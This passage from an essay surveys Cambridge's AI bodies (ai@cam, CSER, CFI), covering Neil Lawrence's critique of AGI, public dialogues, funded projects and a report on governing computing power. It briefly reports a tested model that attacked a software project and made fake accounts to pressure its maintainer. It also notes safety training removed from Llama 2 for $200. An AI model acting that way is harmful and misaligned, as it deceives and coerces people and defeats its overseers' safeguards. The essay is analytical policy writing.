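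However, splitting the risk into two parts does not make it smaller. Amadae's example of leaders who turn to AI in a nuclear crisis includes both of the parts Lawrence describes, and it could still end in nuclear war. More suppliers would mean fewer single points of failure, but also more organisations able to build or misuse a dangerous model. Lawrence's claim that fragility would overwhelm us first is also a guess about timing.

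He also compares what AI may do to culture with what industry has done to nature. Lawrence (2025) compared three speeds of communication in *The Atomic Human*, a talk he gave at CFI that February. Evolution passes on about a ten-millionth of a bit a minute, and people communicate about 20 billion times faster. He argued that people damage ecosystems because they can't see how much slowly accumulated history ecosystems contain, and that a machine could damage human culture in the same way. Lawrence told Koetsier that the builder of the steam engine worried that the boiler might blow up, but could have had no idea what the carbon dioxide would do.

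Lawrence offers this as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but it works better as an argument for a centre like CSER. Engineers could see the danger of exploding boilers and work on it. The same machine also created a planetary danger, and for a long time nobody had the job of looking for it.

### Dangerous abilities without a single scale

Even if Lawrence is right that intelligence has no single scale, a system could still do enormous harm if it could find flaws in software, deceive people and carry out a long plan without help. The model that attacked a software project during the AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. To find out how dangerous such a model is, officials need to test particular abilities, which is what Hogarth's taskforce set out to do.

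Lawrence's account of accountability even gives people who fear AI another reason to fear it. The prospect of prison or disgrace keeps many people from doing harm. If a machine is vulnerable to neither, as he insists, then neither can deter it. It can also exchange information with its copies 300 million times faster than its human overseers can talk.

Lawrence's argument weakens one kind of forecast, in which a machine passes human level and soon outclasses people at everything, including the pursuit of power. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks "full-blown superintelligence" could arrive within two to three years. Lawrence could fairly ask which abilities would be superhuman, but a forecaster who lists them has answered the objection. Lawrence's other reply, given to Hg,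 is that silicon will never be the same as a human intelligence. That is probably true, but a machine does not have to resemble a person to be dangerous.

None of the best-known researchers at CSER and CFI appears to have published a reply to the book, although Lawrence presented his artificial general vehicle analogy at CFI in person. The strongest answer from that side is an earlier paper by José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist associated with CFI, with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates capability, how difficult a task a system can manage, from generality, how evenly it copes with tasks up to that difficulty. A chess program can have high capability and very little generality. On this account, "general" has a meaning that doesn't require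 a single ladder of intelligence. Lawrence could object that somebody still has to choose the tasks, and that the choice depends on what they want the system for. He would have a point, but the question about AGI would then be which tasks to include, and that question is not absurd.

Huw Price's view that machine intelligence is likely to be a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence either, because it would hold if machines took over a large share of the work that now takes human thought.

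### The argument in 2026

AI has improved a great deal since the book came out. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures and now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Some of Lawrence's 2024 remarks look weaker as a result. He told Koetsier that companies might add reasoning to language models, but that he was more interested in the models as an interface. Reasoning has turned out to matter at least as much. "Human-analogue machine" is also a less fitting name for a model that settles a question no human had settled, since it must be doing more than reflecting human culture.

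Lawrence's argument against a single scale of intelligence still holds. A system could settle a mathematical conjecture and yet be a poor judge of what a frightened patient needs to hear, and no single score would describe both abilities.

The proofs don't affect his point about accountability, but accountability seems to matter less for them because a computer can check a formal proof, whoever wrote it. A prison sentence or a decision to stop a patient's treatment can't be checked this way, so it matters much more that somebody has to answer for the result.

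Lawrence's position changed little in 2026. His July slides in Bedford had the same embodiment figures he had shown at CFI. In May he said in Next Frontier AI's interview *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026) that people fixed on simplistic ideas such as an AI race had talked Europe out of its relevance. He was on the jury of a European initiative for frontier AI, so he evidently does not object to building such models. When the interviewer asked about the responsibility this brings, he said there were no simple answers "other than humility". In September he was the guest on The Health Foundation's podcast episode *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026), about how worried people should be after "a slew of doomsday headlines".

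Lawrence's newer work on AI agents goes some way towards providing the practical advice that Clegg found lacking. He co-founded Trent AI, where he has worked on agent security. In the abstract of a talk planned for June 2026, he warned of "agentic debt", which builds up when an organisation delegates work to agents without settling what they may do, what evidence they must provide and how to recover from their mistakes. Incidents can then unfold faster than people can understand them. In March he had proposed giving each agent a time limit for each subtask, after which it must show evidence that it has finished, report uncertainty or call in a human. He also wants organisations to contain agents by default and make their actions reversible. These are safeguards that someone worried about losing control of a far more powerful system would also want.

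## What the three bodies work on and ask of government

In its everyday work, ai@cam asks people what they want from AI, funds researchers to try to build it, and shares what it learns with ministers and councils. Little of the philosophy in Lawrence's book appears in this work.

### Asking the public

In September 2024, ai@cam and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public invited 40 people, 21 in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge, to spend a day discussing AI in public services. The new Labour government had organised its programme around "missions", and the workshops covered four of them: health, education, policing and clean energy. The participants roughly matched the UK population in age, income and ethnicity, and each received £180. They sat in groups of seven or eight with at least one AI specialist, picked problems from a prepared list and discussed whether AI could help.

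*AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports that many participants wanted AI to take paperwork off nurses, teachers and police officers. They were happy for it to look for signs of cancer in scans, as long as a person made the decision and was accountable for it. They were also hard to impress. One person in Liverpool responded to the idea of self-driving vehicles with "it would be nice if the trains just worked, or the buses".

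In the final hour, the groups talked about regulation. They had little trust in the government or the technology industry, and wanted an independent regulator in each sector that could impose restrictions as well as publish guidelines. One Cambridge participant called fears of a robot takeover a distraction, saying "It's not the Terminator we should be scared of", but the power of big companies.

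Lawrence would probably agree with the remark, but it is weak evidence that the public does. Forty people are too few to show what a country thinks, and the organisers had asked them about public services. The prepared problems came from Labour's manifesto and policy papers, so nobody had to weigh hospital waiting lists against a dangerous frontier model. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that many participants raised job losses unprompted, and that the agenda's focus on overworked staff then moved the conversation away from them.

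ai@cam gave the public more influence in its second dialogue, which involved about 100 Cambridgeshire residents between November 2025 and May 2026. They first worked out principles for how councils should use AI, and ai@cam drew on these when it chose which research proposals to fund. Months later the residents came back to question the six winning teams. According to ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026), they cared less about how sophisticated a tool was than about whether it dealt with a real problem. They also objected to using AI to make up for a service that was failing for other reasons.

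### Dementia, fly-tipping and exam choices

ai@cam's main funding scheme, AI-deas, pays for two-year projects and six-month "sprints". Its best-known result so far comes from the psychologist Zoe Kourtzi's team, which built a tool to predict who will develop dementia. ai@cam describes the tool as three times more sensitive than current practice, meaning it catches three times as large a share of the people who go on to develop the disease. It could also cut the number of patients needed for an Alzheimer's drug trial by 90%. Trials need many patients partly because some decline quickly and others hardly at all, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. If researchers can predict each patient's decline, they can compare patients who are expected to decline at similar rates.

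These figures are impressive, but the annual report doesn't include the false alarm rate. NHS doctors will need both numbers, because a test that was positive for everyone would identify every person who later develops dementia and still be useless. The team has set up a company, Prodromic, to bring the tool into the NHS.

The six council projects are smaller, at £25,000 each. One team is using cameras already fitted to bin lorries to spot fly-tipped waste. Another is automating the digitisation of planning maps, which takes an officer from five minutes to more than an hour per map. The team aims to cut that time by at least 75%. The projects have not yet reported results.

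ai@cam's figures for its second and third years, the first set from ai@cam's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), show how it has grown:

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 7 under AI-deas | 29 across four programmes |
| Researchers trained in AI | over 1,500 in total | over 750 more, for a total above 2,000 |
| Outside money won by AI-deas projects | over £200,000 | over £300,000 |
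| Work with government | nine departments | three departments, four regulators, ten local authorities |

ai@cam also says it supported more than £150 million in funding bids in 2025–26. This is money that people have asked for, about 500 times as much as the AI-deas projects have secured. The report is partly an appeal for more investment, so it naturally shows the programme at its best. It does include one result that an AI salesman would have left out. A team that wanted AI to check whether students' exam choices followed the rules found that an ordinary computer script did most of the job.

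### What ai@cam asks of government

Lawrence put the programme's main request most bluntly in a July 2024 message to the next prime minister, reproduced in ai@cam's *Professor Neil Lawrence on AI regulation* (2024). The prime minister could listen to the technology companies, he said, but should "not stop listening to the people". He wanted a public sector strong enough to regulate AI for the whole country, and warned that a superficial approach was "sowing the seeds of 10,000 Horizon scandals". In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their tills.

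Lawrence now has some influence over how the medicines regulator does this. He chairs a working group for a national commission on AI in healthcare, which the regulator set up to recommend new rules.

On infrastructure, ai@cam worked with two other Cambridge centres on a 2025 brief about sovereign AI, a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. They argued that Britain has strong research and has invested in AI, but that its policies on innovation, industry, competition and public purchasing don't fit together. One ministry could, for instance, fund British AI firms while another signs a ten-year contract with an American firm. This mismatch leaves the country dependent on suppliers it can't easily replace.

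In public services, ai@cam wants researchers to design tools with the staff who will use them. Montgomery makes this case in ai@cam's *Connecting AI to public benefit* (2025), where Lawrence also dismisses talk of AGI as "vaporware", a product that companies advertise before building it. The post adds, without quoting him, that the focus on this speculative future distracts attention from what AI could do now. In most of ai@cam's documents, such criticism comes only from Lawrence. Here the programme makes it too, though in a short promotional piece that is far from a considered policy on existential risk.

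### A proposal to govern computing power

Much of the AI policy work on the existential-risk side comes from AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme that CSER and CFI share. Its researchers study how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society" and what could be done about them. Its director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also leads projects on AI governance with researchers in China, according to the Centre for Science and Policy.

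*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can best keep track of advanced AI through the chips it runs on. The report, published that February by 19 authors from several institutions, is a good example of the proposals from this circle. Haydn Belfield, one of the three lead contacts, gave CFI as his affiliation, and Shahar Avin gave CSER. Five authors were at OpenAI, a company that such policies would regulate.

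An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them, as the American government discovered in the 1970s when it failed to restrict a method of encryption. Computing power is easier to control because it depends on chips. A large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws as much electricity as a town, and there were only about 140 data centres of the largest class in 2023, so governments can find them. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. It also helps that so few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designed over 90% of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that TSMC needs.

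Sastry and colleagues think that waiting to regulate how people use a finished model, as governments do with most products, would be too late for the worst dangers. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original, so once thieves steal a model or its developer puts it online, nobody can find all the copies.

The paper sets out a dozen possible policies without endorsing any of them. One is an international registry of AI chips. The factory would give each chip a hard-to-forge identifier, and everyone who sold or resold the chip would report the transfer. Auditors could then trace where a missing chip left the supply chain. Cloud companies could also have to report customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, much as banks report large cash payments. More drastic ideas include chips that can't connect in large numbers, and a rule that several parties must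 consent before a risky training run can start.

Ordinary computer users would hardly notice. AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and the reporting threshold under discussion, from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, was $10^{26}$ operations. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting that much computing at no less than $100 million. Their own assumptions imply a good deal more. A chip capable of 990 trillion operations a second, working at 30% of that speed, would need about 94 million hours, and at $5.60 an hour the bill comes to

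$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times \$5.60 \approx \$520 \text{ million}.$$

The $100 million figure fits GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations. Either way, no university laboratory would come near the threshold.

### What its authors concede

The paper also describes the drawbacks of controlling computing power. A regulator that knew who was training which AI models would be a tempting target for spies. Governments could abuse their control, or companies could capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Export controls had already led to smuggling, and they give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can monitor.

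Some dangerous models also need little computing power. Training AlphaFold 2 took less than a thousandth of the threshold, and a similar model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen. It also takes little computing power or money to make a safe model unsafe. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with one chip and $200.

The most serious concession is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations every year. If the number needed fell to a third each year, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations in one year would need only about $10^{25}$ two years later, and would fall below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need the most computing power, so regulators could keep watching the developers of those models. This is a good answer if the danger comes from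 being ahead of everyone else, as with a model that can break into computers faster than defenders can repair them. It is much weaker for a model that can help to make a pathogen, because that help is just as dangerous after better models come out. Computing limits might delay the spread of such an ability by a few years, which could be long enough to prepare a vaccine or a screening system, but they can't prevent it for good.

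### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers at CSER and CFI have spent years arguing against dividing the field into near-term and long-term work. That division would put ai@cam in the near term, CSER in the long term and CFI somewhere in between.

CFI has good reason to dislike a division between AI's present harms and its extreme risks, since its own researchers work on both. CFI's page *Stephen Cave* lists books he has co-edited on the stories people tell about AI and on feminism and AI. His colleagues work on discrimination, while the programme CFI shares with CSER studies extreme risks.

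Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake for people concerned with AI's near-term and long-term problems to split into two camps. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER at the time. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, because these may shape what happens later. For instance, a duty to report accidents with hospital software could later cover far more powerful systems. People working on current problems could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

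In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain they are and how severe. Some writers switched between questions within a single definition, defining near-term issues as those that exist today and long-term issues as those that need more advanced AI.

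The confusion has led people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

The four questions sort the Cambridge work rather differently from the usual labels. Kourtzi's dementia tool, the nuclear crisis that Amadae worries about and the dangers behind the computing report compare as follows:

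| | Dementia tool | AI in a nuclear crisis | Dangerous frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Already exists | Already exists | Partly still to come |
| When would the effects come? | Within a few years | At any time | Within years, and perhaps for good |
| How certain are they? | Trials can measure them | Very uncertain | Very uncertain |
| How severe are they? | One patient at a time | Millions of deaths | Up to extinction |

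On the first two questions, Amadae's example is closer to the dementia tool than to the fear of future models. CSER and ai@cam differ mainly on the last two. ai@cam picks problems that people already have and can describe, and it can find out whether a tool helped. CSER accepts much more uncertainty because the harm could be so great.

A common complaint about CSER's subject is that it is hypothetical. CSER's co-founder Price (2023) objected to press coverage that dismissed existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". It is fair to call a catastrophe that hasn't happened hypothetical, but that uncertainty doesn't settle how much a government should spend on preventing one. Between outbreaks, most of what a government does about pandemics also concerns events that haven't happened.

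Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about existing AI whose effects last for decades, a combination that the two labels hide. They asked, for example, whether unfair algorithms could make inequality permanent. Lawrence's 10,000 Horizon scandals fit this description, and perhaps so does his fear of what machines may do to human culture. These long-term effects are a natural subject for ai@cam and CFI to work on together.

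### Shared ground and shared people

The three bodies have more people in common than their documents suggest. The economist Diane Coyle, who co-wrote the computing report, is on ai@cam's steering group. ai@cam's staff profile *Sean O hEigeartaigh* lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as one of its researchers. But the computing report carries a notice that its authors don't all agree with every claim in it, so Coyle's and Avin's names on it don't make a chip registry the policy of ai@cam and CSER respectively. A centre's publications are also only a rough guide to what it thinks most important, because researchers also write about whatever funders will pay for.

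The ai@cam dialogue and the computing report overlap on several points, though. Participants in the dialogue asked for regulators who could enforce rules, and most of the report's policies would need officials who could do the same. Neither would leave safety to the companies. Both also raise concerns about concentrated power, although the report's concerns extend to governments as well as firms.

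*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on the same divide, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" for such cases. In an agreement of this kind, people support the same measure for different reasons. Someone afraid of misdiagnosis and someone afraid of extinction could both vote for a law that makes companies disclose serious incidents. They would disagree once the regulator had to decide whether its inspectors should spend the year on hospital software or on pathogens.

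Funding has so far caused less conflict than one might expect from Lawrence's complaints about the Frontier AI Taskforce. An AI-deas project on cities has won more than £200,000 through the AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor, to develop guidance on how councils should use AI. That is more than the £180,000 that central government gave ai@cam's own programme for councils. Lawrence had feared that a central team of specialists would struggle to help the rest of the public sector, but the institute is now paying Cambridge researchers to provide that help. The sum is very small compared with the institute's budget, but ai@cam has benefited from the attention to frontier risk as well as competing with it.

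A harder conflict concerns suppliers. A chip registry is feasible because a handful of companies control the supply, but ai@cam's brief on sovereign AI treats dependence on a few suppliers as a weakness. If Britain and other countries built independent sources of advanced chips, a registry would have to cover more factories and would need more governments to cooperate. The two aims are compatible only up to a point. A government could spread access to computing power widely, as Sastry and colleagues themselves suggest, while the chips still came from a few factories, but it would remain dependent on those suppliers.

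The bodies' proposals also need different laws. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, ran without AI chips, so limits on computing power would not have stopped it. The Post Office needed someone with the authority to question the software's output. A regulator for each sector could do that, but could not tell whether a company abroad was training a model able to attack the power grid.

Sastry and colleagues would restrict controls on computing power to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and leave most others to fines and compensation. This limit is sensible for computing power, because the controls are blunt and easy to abuse, but it would be too narrow as a general rule for AI. Some of the Horizon victims went to prison, and compensation cannot give them those years back. Such cases call for checks before a system is used, which residents did on a small scale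 when they questioned ai@cam's projects before any council relied on them.
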